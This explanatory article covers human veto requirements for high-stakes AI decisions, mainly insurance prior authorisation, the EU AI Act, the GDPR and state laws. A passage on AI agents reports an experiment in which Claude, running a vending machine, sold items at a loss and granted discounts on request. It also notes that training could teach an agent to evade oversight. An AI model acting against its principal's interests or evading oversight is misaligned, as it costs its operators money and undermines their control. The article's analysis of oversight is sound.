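# Human veto requirements for high-stakes AI decisions in engineering, medicine and defence

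## What a human veto over a machine decision is

A human veto over a machine decision is an arrangement that lets a named person refuse a machine's output before it takes effect or set it aside afterwards. Hospitals, insurers, engineering firms and armed forces use such arrangements, sometimes because a law or professional rule requires it. Most writing on the subject describes them with a spatial metaphor, in which a person "in the loop" approves each decision, while a person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and intervenes when something goes wrong. The metaphor is loose, and Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that people use "in the loop" both for a worker who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

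Some other terms are more exact. The decision chain is the series of steps from data, through a machine's output and any human review, to an action in the world. The reviewer is the person who holds the veto in a given case, and an override is the reviewer's refusal or replacement of the machine's output. A decision-support system is software that recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. The provider is the organisation that makes an AI system and the deployer is the one that uses it; one company can be both. (American insurers also call doctors and hospitals "providers", an unrelated use of the word.)

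### One refusal, from data to action

American health insurers require doctors to ask permission before providing certain kinds of care, a process called prior authorisation. MRI and CT scans are typical examples, according to the NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), a draft from the association of US state insurance regulators. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 survey in which 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorisation.

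Suppose a doctor orders an MRI for a patient with back pain, and the insurer's software recommends refusing it. The chain runs roughly as follows:

1. The doctor's office enters the patient's details and the reason for the scan. If someone leaves out the months of physiotherapy that failed, the request looks weak. The doctor or the office staff can still correct it.
2. The software compares the request with the insurer's criteria and gives it a score. Above a certain threshold it approves the scan automatically. No person sees the request at this point, but some person chose the threshold.
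3. Below the threshold, the request goes to a nurse or doctor at the insurer, together with the recommendation to refuse. The insurer's doctor can override the recommendation and approve the scan.
4. The insurer sends out the refusal. The patient or the treating doctor can appeal, usually to the insurer and then to an outside body.
5. The patient goes without the scan, pays for it privately, or has a cheaper test.

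In 2024 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore, a firm that reviews such requests for insurers covering about 100 million people, works in much this way. Its algorithm can approve a request but cannot refuse one, and only doctors can issue a final denial. Former employees said the company could change the predicted chance of approval below which a request goes to its staff. Raising that threshold from 75% to 95%, for example, would send more requests to human reviewers and lead to more refusals. One former EviCore doctor said a supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour. EviCore's owner, Cigna, replied that the company used algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care.

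The rule that only a doctor may refuse was in force throughout, but whoever set the threshold could still change the number of refusals without reading any patient's file.

### Four ways for a person to stop a machine

An approval requirement is a rule that a machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, if an insurer's doctor must sign every refusal, the software can recommend a refusal, but it doesn't take effect until the doctor signs.

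Under an objection window, the machine acts unless a person objects in time. The software might schedule the refusal to go out at five o'clock the next day unless the doctor stops it. Many insurance plans could not lawfully work this way because, as Mello and colleagues note, they must have a medical professional review every denial. Objection windows are better suited to decisions where waiting for a signature would take too long.

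An emergency stop halts the whole system, whatever cases it is working on. If refusals of back scans double overnight after a software update, the insurer's medical director might switch the software off and send every request to staff. Refusals already sent remain in force until someone deals with them.

Review after the event is anything a person does once the output has taken effect, such as hearing appeals, carrying out audits or reading logs. It can sometimes reverse a decision, but in other cases it can only improve later ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studies a setting in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and comment on its answers. The comments may improve the system, but only after the student has read the answer.

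### What happens when nobody answers

Each of these arrangements has a default on silence, which is what the system does if the reviewer does not answer in time. This default can matter more than the veto.

If the insurer's doctor is ill for two weeks and misses the deadline for reviewing the MRI request, the outcome depends on which rules apply. For a patient with a Medicare Advantage plan (private insurance that delivers the federal health programme for older Americans), federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, treat the missed deadline as a refusal, which the patient may appeal. In 2025 Indiana adopted the opposite default, under which the scan automatically counts as authorised if the reviewing body misses its deadline (Counsel Stack, *Automatic authorization for failure to comply with deadlines or requirements*, 2026). North Dakota gives insurers seven calendar days for ordinary requests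 and 72 hours for urgent ones, after which the service goes ahead, and Nebraska has a similar law, according to Becker's *5 states reforming prior authorization in 2026* (2026).

With the same software, doctor and illness, a patient whose request is delayed gets the scan in Indiana but a right of appeal under the federal rule. The federal default helps patients in one way, by giving them a refusal to appeal against instead of an endless wait. But it also means a request can be refused without any doctor having looked at it. In Indiana, an insurer that wants to refuse has to find a reviewer in time.

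Once an insurer refuses coverage, it is up to the patient to challenge the decision. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials that year, and that insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Of every 1,000 denials, insurers therefore reversed about 93 at least partly on appeal, while 885 stood because nobody challenged them. The appeal figures cannot establish how many of those 885 were wrong, because nobody examined them a second time. The share may be lower than among appealed denials, since people probably appeal when they have a good case.

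A default can also apply at a later stage. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This does not happen in Medicaid managed care or the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in the other two markets. Federal inspectors have suggested that insurers consider the first appeal more carefully when they expect automatic outside review. This could plausibly explain the difference, but the markets also differ in other ways.

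Sometimes a machine's decision takes effect because the person it affects does not respond. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment claims. MIDAS flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. It then charged them with fraud and, if no reply came, began to take their tax refunds and wages, although they formally had a chance to object.

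### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose replacing the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether the process still produces a decision when the person is removed. If it cannot, the person is in the loop and the involvement is constitutive, like a gate. An approval requirement fits this category, however routine the signature. If the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them, as with an objection window, the person is on the loop and the involvement is corrective, like a switch.

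In the influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, human approval is level 5 and human veto is level 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step up in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the human has. They have a point, because if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

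They further divide corrective involvement by timing. It is synchronous when the person can intervene before an output takes effect, and asynchronous when the person reviews past operations and adjusts the system for the future. In the anticipatory form, the person sets limits in advance and revises them based on results. Whoever adjusts EviCore's threshold seems to fit the anticipatory form. An insurance appeal fits the scheme less well because it reverses a particular refusal after that refusal has taken effect.

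The classification also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The EviCore doctor is a gate for refusals, but the software can approve requests without a doctor. If Indiana's deadline is added, a refusal still needs a doctor, but a request that no doctor refuses in time is approved. The doctor is then a switch for the request as a whole, while remaining a gate for refusals.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person with the preparation and position to monitor a system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is a gate but not an overseer. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop. They also see a difficulty when the same person is both gate and overseer, such as an insurer's doctor who issues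 refusals and is also supposed to notice when the software goes wrong. They propose a second, independent overseer who looks at patterns across many cases, and a design that reveals disagreements between the reviewer and outside benchmarks.

Reviewers also differ in how far their judgement is independent of the machine. Baum and Laux call the pairing complementary if the person could have reached the same judgement by other means, and hybrid if the judgement depends on the machine's way of representing the case. They treat this as a matter of degree. A doctor who reads the patient's whole file is at the complementary end. A doctor who has learned over years to think about back pain in terms of the software's risk categories has moved towards the hybrid end, and may be slow to notice what the categories leave out.

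### What a veto is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play. Some, such as slowing a process down or preserving a job, have nothing to do with making better decisions. Three purposes matter most for a veto.

One purpose of a human veto is to catch errors. The machine may have a fact wrong, or its output may be right for most patients but wrong for a particular one. Crootof and colleagues describe a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, applied to a patient who refuses them on religious grounds. A machine's outputs may also be systematically biased. In Michigan, an audit found that 93% of the fraud findings MIDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those where a human reviewer took part. If the two groups of cases were comparable, human review more than halved the error rate but still left it very high.

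A veto may also keep a named person answerable. This is fair if the person has the power, information and time to decide. Otherwise, the person becomes what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result that others determined.

Another argument for a human veto rests on the dignity of the person affected and that person's right to contest the decision. A contributor to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, argues that the state owes litigants a hearing before someone who can understand what a prison term or the loss of benefits is like, and cites the American rule that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called a stronger version of the argument, that automated decisions are degrading in themselves, "neo-Luddite". A more modest version is that a human matters because they can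 listen to an explanation and change the result.

A rule can achieve one of these purposes and miss the others. The doctor who signs a refusal every four minutes gives the insurer a name to put on the letter, but will probably miss many errors, and the patient has spoken to nobody. A yearly audit by statisticians might find far more of the software's mistakes, but it would not give the patient a hearing. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats a harsher criticism, that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. This criticism is strongest where a rule requires a human but does not specify what the human should do.

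### Why a veto comes under pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mello and colleagues worry that AI-written summaries encourage it by giving the insurer's reviewer a fixed idea of the right answer in advance.

A human veto can become a rubber stamp, where someone approves decisions without really examining them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving every case as the strongest but slowest form of control, which decays into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, and reading them all at four minutes each would take about 3.5 million hours. Having a person monitor the system instead saves time, but it relies on vigilance, which also fades. Some decisions happen too fast for anyone to review. Baum and Laux mention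 automatic emergency braking, which is over before a driver could object, so people can only adjust its settings beforehand.

It is also not obvious why a person should correct a machine that is more accurate than they are. Many AI systems are built in the hope that they will decide better than experts, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes. The same paper cites cases in which operators did catch a system's errors, and describes the evidence as mixed.

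Two measures help here. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer stops. The wrongful veto rate is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer overrules. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the catch rate is *c* and the wrongful veto rate is *w*, then review lowers the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

A hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct outputs (both figures are invented). If 100 out of 1,000 recommendations to refuse a scan are wrong, the reviewer corrects 60 of them but wrongly overrules 45 others, so total errors fall from 100 to 85. If better software gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 6 but wrongly overrules about 50, so total errors rise from 10 to about 54. This reviewer reduces total errors only when the machine errs in more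 than about 7.7% of cases.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but in this example they are not. If the reviewer wrongly overrules a refusal, the insurer pays for a needless scan, whereas letting a wrong refusal through may leave a tumour undetected. Even with the better software, review would be worth having if a wrongly refused scan did more than about eight times the harm of a needless one.

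## How a veto is written into law, and what the general AI and data laws require

A rule that a doctor must review every refusal does not specify what the doctor has to read, how long the doctor has, or what happens to the patient if the doctor is unavailable. A complete veto clause settles nine points: which decisions trigger the veto, who holds it, what that person must see, how much time they have, what happens if they don't respond, how people who overrule the machine are protected, what reasons must be given, what records must be kept, and what exceptions apply in emergencies. If the clause omits any of these, an organisation that doesn't want the veto can usually use the omission to avoid it.

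### A model clause

Here is an invented clause for a health insurer whose software assesses requests for scans.

1. *Trigger.* If software has scored a request or made a recommendation on it, the insurer may not refuse, reduce or delay the scan until a reviewer has approved that outcome.
2. *Holder.* The reviewer is a named doctor, qualified in the relevant field, who can authorise the scan without anyone else's consent.
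3. *Information.* Before deciding, the reviewer reads the patient's records and the treating doctor's reasons. The reviewer can also see the software's output, the main factors behind it and its known weaknesses.
4. *Time.* The reviewer decides within seven days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. The insurer may not set a quota that prevents a full reading of the file.
5. *Silence.* If no reviewer has decided by the deadline, the insurer must pay for the scan.
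6. *Protection.* The insurer may not reward, discipline or dismiss a reviewer for how often the reviewer overrides the software.
7. *Reasons.* A reviewer who refuses a scan explains why, with reference to the patient's records.
8. *Records.* The insurer keeps the output, the decision, the reasons and the time spent for three years, and shows them to the regulator on request.
9. *Emergencies.* If a disaster or system failure makes review impossible, the insurer may authorise scans without it but may not refuse them. The exception lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator renews it.

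If the trigger covered only refusals "made by" software, the insurer would reply that its software only recommends and its doctors do the refusing, so the clause would never apply. The clause also needs the word "delay", because a patient whose request sits in a queue for six weeks goes without a scan for that time. Without the rule on who may hold the veto, the insurer could give it to a clerk, or to a doctor who needs a manager's signature to disagree with the software but not to agree with it.

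A doctor who sees only the software's summary can check whether the recommendation follows from the summary, but not whether the summary left out the failed physiotherapy. Full records help little if the doctor has about four minutes to read them, the pace a former EviCore doctor described. California's SB 947, a 2026 bill on automated decisions at work, drafts this part differently. It would have a person look for independent evidence before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker based on a system's output, so that the reviewer has something to compare the output with.

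If the clause sets no default for when a reviewer doesn't respond, the insurer can save money by employing too few reviewers and letting requests wait. If the default is refusal, the insurer also avoids paying for the scans. Protection for reviewers can be written in one sentence. Without it, the insurer could cut a doctor's bonus for each override, which would discourage the doctor from using the veto.

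Reviewers who must give reasons are more likely to look for them in the file. Some will paste in a stock phrase instead, which is why the clause mentions the patient's records. Without records of the reviews, nobody outside the company could find out that one doctor had approved 400 refusals in an afternoon. If the clause had no emergency exception, staff would probably ignore it in the first flood or cyberattack, and might go on ignoring it. An exception with no end date would be worse than none, since an insurer short of doctors could declare an emergency and never call it off.

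### The EU AI Act: a person must be able to override

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need an outside safety assessment. Others are because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, credit, public benefits, policing and border control.

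Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) covers human oversight of both groups. The provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

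Nothing in this list requires the system to wait for a person before it acts. A provider could comply by requiring approval first, by allowing a period for objections, or by letting the system act at once and a supervisor undo the result. The choice depends on what is "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

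Article 14(5) is stricter. It requires human approval of matches made by remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd and compares them with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are probably the most interested in the technology, and the exception has no end date.

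Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Otherwise they may organise the work as they like.

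Article 26 also contains a better emergency exception than the one in Article 14(5). Police who use a system to identify a suspect from recorded material must get authorisation from a court or an independent-minded equivalent, an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can ask up to 48 hours after using the system. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. Police can therefore act quickly, but someone else soon examines what they did. (The first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence needs no authorisation.)

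Compared with the model clause, the two articles are fairly strong on who holds the veto and what that person must understand. They set no general deadline for the reviewer and no default outcome if the reviewer does not respond. They do not expressly protect a reviewer who often overrules the system, although a regulator could read "necessary support" to include such protection and enough time for the review. They also do not require the reviewer to give reasons, but Article 86 lets people affected by many high-risk systems ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision.

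Critics also doubt that people can do what Article 14 expects of them. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), an essay on human control in EU technology law, criticises the Act for assuming that people have "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor, detect, interpret and intervene. Reviewers may not understand the system well enough to do any of this, in which case they provide little actual oversight.

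### When the duties start, and whether adding a person avoids them

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

One reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "override" means in practice. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. They were still preparing the one on human oversight.

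A system already on the market before the cut-off date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the rules for high-risk systems by arguing that its software only advises and a person decides. Classification depends on the use the provider intends for the system, and a human reviewer does not change that use. A high-risk system must have human oversight, so oversight cannot also be the reason a system is not high-risk. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft more narrowly, as a rule about reviewers who cannot in fact overturn the output. But the draft makes no such distinction, so even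 a reviewer with full power to overrule the system does not change its classification.

There is an exemption for Annex III systems with minor roles. It covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for unusual patterns in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. Human involvement can help to show that a system's role really is minor. The Commission's examples give an idea of where the line falls:

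- Software that sorts the documents in a visa file into folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary" can be exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful".
- Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can be exempt. It stays high-risk if it recommends what to do in the particular case, even though the officer makes the decision.

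The exemption never covers profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their health or reliability. This rule alone will disqualify many systems that score people.

The provider judges whether it qualifies, and national authorities supervise. The guidelines are a draft, which was open for comment until 23 July 2026. The European Commission acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

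### "Solely automated": the GDPR, SCHUFA and the UK

European data protection law has regulated automated decisions for much longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

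Organisations can try to get around the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice ruled on a version of this in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

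The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender making the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not have made a decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it.

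After SCHUFA, a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human reviews it last, depending on how much the reviewer relies on the machine. National courts can also examine this reliance, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's driver dismissals was little more than symbolic. But neither the GDPR nor the SCHUFA ruling specifies how strong the reliance must be. If a bank follows the score in 99% of refusals, it may be that nobody thinks about the cases, or that the score is good and a careful person usually agrees with it.

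The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling.

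Article 22B largely keeps the old restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations can automate most other significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

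British law lets a lender refuse an ordinary loan automatically, but a person must then get involved if the applicant asks. An insurer that used health records to refuse a scan would face the stricter rule.

### "Materially influenced": Colorado

Colorado's new law, SB26-189, applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. It does not use the word "solely". Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it replaces the state's earlier AI Act from 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026).

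Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output has material influence on a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law still covers a decision that a human reviews, unless the output no longer has material influence on it.

The organisation must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. They can then ask it to correct wrong data, and can request "meaningful human review" by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, looks at the original evidence and does not simply default to the system's output.

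This review happens after the decision, and only if the applicant asks for it. The organisation must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. The statute also sets no deadline for the review, though the state's attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the law by 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to correct the violation.

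The law has large exemptions. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms. It also exempts medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, and most decisions by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers and most doctors and hospitals. So although the law covers decisions about insurance and health care, a patient whose insurer refuses an MRI would usually have no right to human review under it.

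### One loan under three tests

A refused loan is a better case for comparing the laws because all three cover lending. Suppose a credit agency's AI system gives an applicant a score of 41 out of 100, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone below 50. For comparison, assume that the GDPR, Colorado's law and the AI Act's high-risk rules all apply. What the bank's employee does matters more under some of these laws than under others.

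| What happens at the bank | Solely automated? (GDPR) | Materially influenced? (Colorado) | Able to override? (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the loan without any employee | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an assigned person can reverse refusals and stop the system |
| An employee clicks "refuse" after 20 seconds | Probably, because the bank draws strongly on the score | Yes | Yes by design, but the bank may be in breach of Article 26 |
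| An employee studies the file for half an hour and refuses, partly because of the score | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

Under the GDPR, the answer depends on the quality of the human review. Under Colorado's law, it is the same in every row because the score affected the outcome each time. Under the AI Act, it depends mostly on whether a capable person could have intervened, even if nobody did.

Each law also gives the applicant different rights. The GDPR forbids a solely automated refusal unless an exception applies, and under the contract exception the applicant can insist that a human review the decision. In the third row the applicant does not have that right, because a human has already made the decision. In all three rows, Colorado's law gives the applicant an explanation and perhaps a review. The AI Act requires the bank to tell the applicant that it used a high-risk system, and gives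 the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a new decision.

A bank can meet each test on paper. To meet the GDPR's test, it can have employees sign every refusal and overturn a few so that its statistics don't look too uniform. SCHUFA makes this riskier, but the applicant would need evidence of how the bank generally treats scores, and the bank holds that evidence.

In Colorado the bank could drop the score and have software write a summary for the employee instead. The law excludes tools that solely summarise or organise information for certain kinds of human review. It also excludes any summary that contains no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that opens with three missed payments and mentions the applicant's new job only in the last line may influence the employee as much as a score would. The attorney general's rules may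 have to settle whether such a summary contains an "inference". The bank could also admit that the summary influences the outcome and argue that human review of small loans is not commercially reasonable.

The AI Act is probably the easiest of the three to satisfy formally. The bank needs a working override button, a training certificate and a named employee, who may have to get through 60 files an hour. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 concerns a capability, which regulators cannot observe directly. They can see that someone was assigned and trained, but this is poor evidence that the person can still recognise a bad output.

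### Does Article 14 fit AI agents?

All three tests are easiest to apply when there is one output and one decision. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems, often without asking anyone in between. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act's oversight rules suit such systems badly. Agents make it harder to rely on the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that it is clear who is responsible for what.

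Their opening example is a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave generous discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. No single output caused the failure. Each discount was small, so a supervisor who could override any sale would have had trouble choosing which one to stop. Models have improved a lot since then, but an error spread over many small steps is still hard to catch by reviewing one step at a time.

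*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial reply. The Act does not define agents because lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems whatever their design, and its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy". Article 14 likewise ties oversight to the level of autonomy. On this view, the legal duty already exists and the provider must work out how to meet it, starting with a full list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

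One of their examples is a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. The Act classes this use as high-risk. An employer could let the agent schedule interviews by itself but require a person's approval before any rejection goes out, because a rejection matters to the candidate and is hard to take back. However, a recruiter who approves 300 rejections in a batch is unlikely to open the CV of the candidate ranked 180th, so the employer would need another check on the ranking, such as a close reading of a random sample of CVs.

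Nannini and colleagues also concede that training by trial and error could teach an agent to evade oversight, and that an agent's behaviour can drift after it goes into use. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. I think this is less damaging to the Act than it sounds.

The high-risk rules are arguably meant to keep an agent out of hiring and credit decisions if its provider cannot tell how the agent has changed.

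The objection is stronger for agents outside the high-risk categories, because Article 14 does not apply to them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines would narrow this gap by treating linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider could not split a recruitment agent into harmless-looking modules and claim an exemption for each. They would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it.

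If the final guidelines keep these positions, providers of many general-purpose agents will have to offer a way to halt them "in a safe state" from December 2027. It is not obvious what a safe state would be for the recruitment agent. If someone stops it after it has rejected half the candidates and booked interviews with a few others, the employer has to decide whether to honour the interviews, withdraw the rejections or start again.

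## Medicine: sign-off on diagnoses, treatment and insurance refusals

The EU's AI Act largely lets the provider decide when a person must act. American health law is often more specific. It may state which profession must sign off, and may require a signature for one answer but not for the opposite one.

### Why California reserves refusals for clinicians

Health insurers usually pay only for care that is "medically necessary", meaning that the patient's condition justifies it. *California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may do so.

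California's requirement that clinicians review medical necessity predates the current wave of AI. A State Assembly analysis of SB 1120 lists it as existing law. The bill added rules for the software and a list of what the clinician must consider. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. The state must be able to inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

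The statute is most naturally read as allowing insurers to automate approvals. It lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve a request and does not expressly bar software from doing the same. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination, but that sentence refers back to the rule on refusals.

Supporters of the bill argued that an algorithm does "not fully know and understand a patient's medical history", according to a statement from the California State Senate. That applies equally to approvals, so it doesn't by itself explain why the law requires human review only for refusals. A better explanation is that every request already reflects the judgement of a doctor who has seen the patient. A refusal, unlike an approval, overrules that doctor, so the law requires someone with similar training to make the decision.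 Insurers also have a reason to find wrong approvals, because they pay for them. Wrong refusals harm patients, most of whom never appeal.

Because the rule requires human review only for refusals, the software can approve unnecessary spinal surgery, which can injure a patient, without anyone at the insurer having to read the request. Clinicians also see only the requests that the software doubted, so they have no approvals to compare them with and may come to expect a refusal before opening a file.

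### One refusal, from algorithm to letter

Take the patient with back pain again, now with a Californian insurer. The facts are invented, but the duties are those in SB 1120.

On Monday the insurer receives the request for an MRI, with the patient's records. Its criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan. The software finds only four weeks in the records, scores the request at 38 out of 100 and recommends refusing it. The software is not allowed to send the refusal, offer an X-ray instead (a modification) or hold the request back because of its low score (a delay).

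The file goes to a doctor competent to judge back imaging, who must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software's summary is not on that list. The reviewer has to decide whether this patient needs the scan, not just whether the software counted the weeks of physiotherapy correctly. If the treating doctor writes that the patient's left foot has begun to drag, a nerve may be in danger, and the reviewer should probably approve the scan however little physiotherapy the patient has had.

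Suppose instead that the letter mentions no such sign and that the patient is improving. The reviewer has five business days, until the following Monday, to decide. If the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health, the limit is 72 hours. On Thursday afternoon the reviewer refuses the scan. The insurer must tell the treating doctor within 24 hours and write to the patient within two business days.

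The letter must explain the refusal clearly and concisely, describe the criteria, state the clinical reasons and explain how to file a grievance. "Does not meet criteria" would not be enough. An adequate explanation might read, "Your records show four weeks of physiotherapy, with improvement, and no weakness or numbness. Our criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy before an MRI in such cases." The written notice to the treating doctor must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the refusal.

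SB 1120 is strong on several points of the model clause, including the trigger, the holder and the reasons, but weaker on silence. If the insurer misses the deadline, the state may fine it, but the patient doesn't automatically get the scan, as they would in Indiana. The deadline also starts to run only once the insurer has the information it reasonably needs, so software that automatically asks for more records can delay the start. The insurer may request only necessary information, and when it cannot decide in time it must explain in writing what is missing. It is unclear from the text whether an automated request can itself be a forbidden delay.

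The section sets no minimum time for reading a file and does not protect reviewers who often disagree with the software. A doctor who opened the file for 40 seconds could sign the same letter, with reasons the software drafted. The telephone number may be the best safeguard, since the treating doctor can call and ask what the reviewer read.

### Other states, and plans outside their reach

Several states passed related laws in 2025, with small but important differences in wording. Under Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, an AI algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary. Texas's SB 815 bars the firms that review requests from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent medical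 judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland adopted much of California's approach.

If a doctor clicks "refuse" after a few seconds because the software recommends it, a Nebraska insurer could argue that the algorithm was not the sole basis for the refusal, since a doctor also took part. In Texas, the argument would be about whether the system "partly" made the refusal or only advised the doctor. Arizona's wording fits this case best because it describes what the doctor has to do. It is also the hardest to enforce, since a regulator would need evidence of how the doctor reached the decision.

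None of these laws covers everyone in its state. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating the health plans that many large employers fund themselves, and it overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

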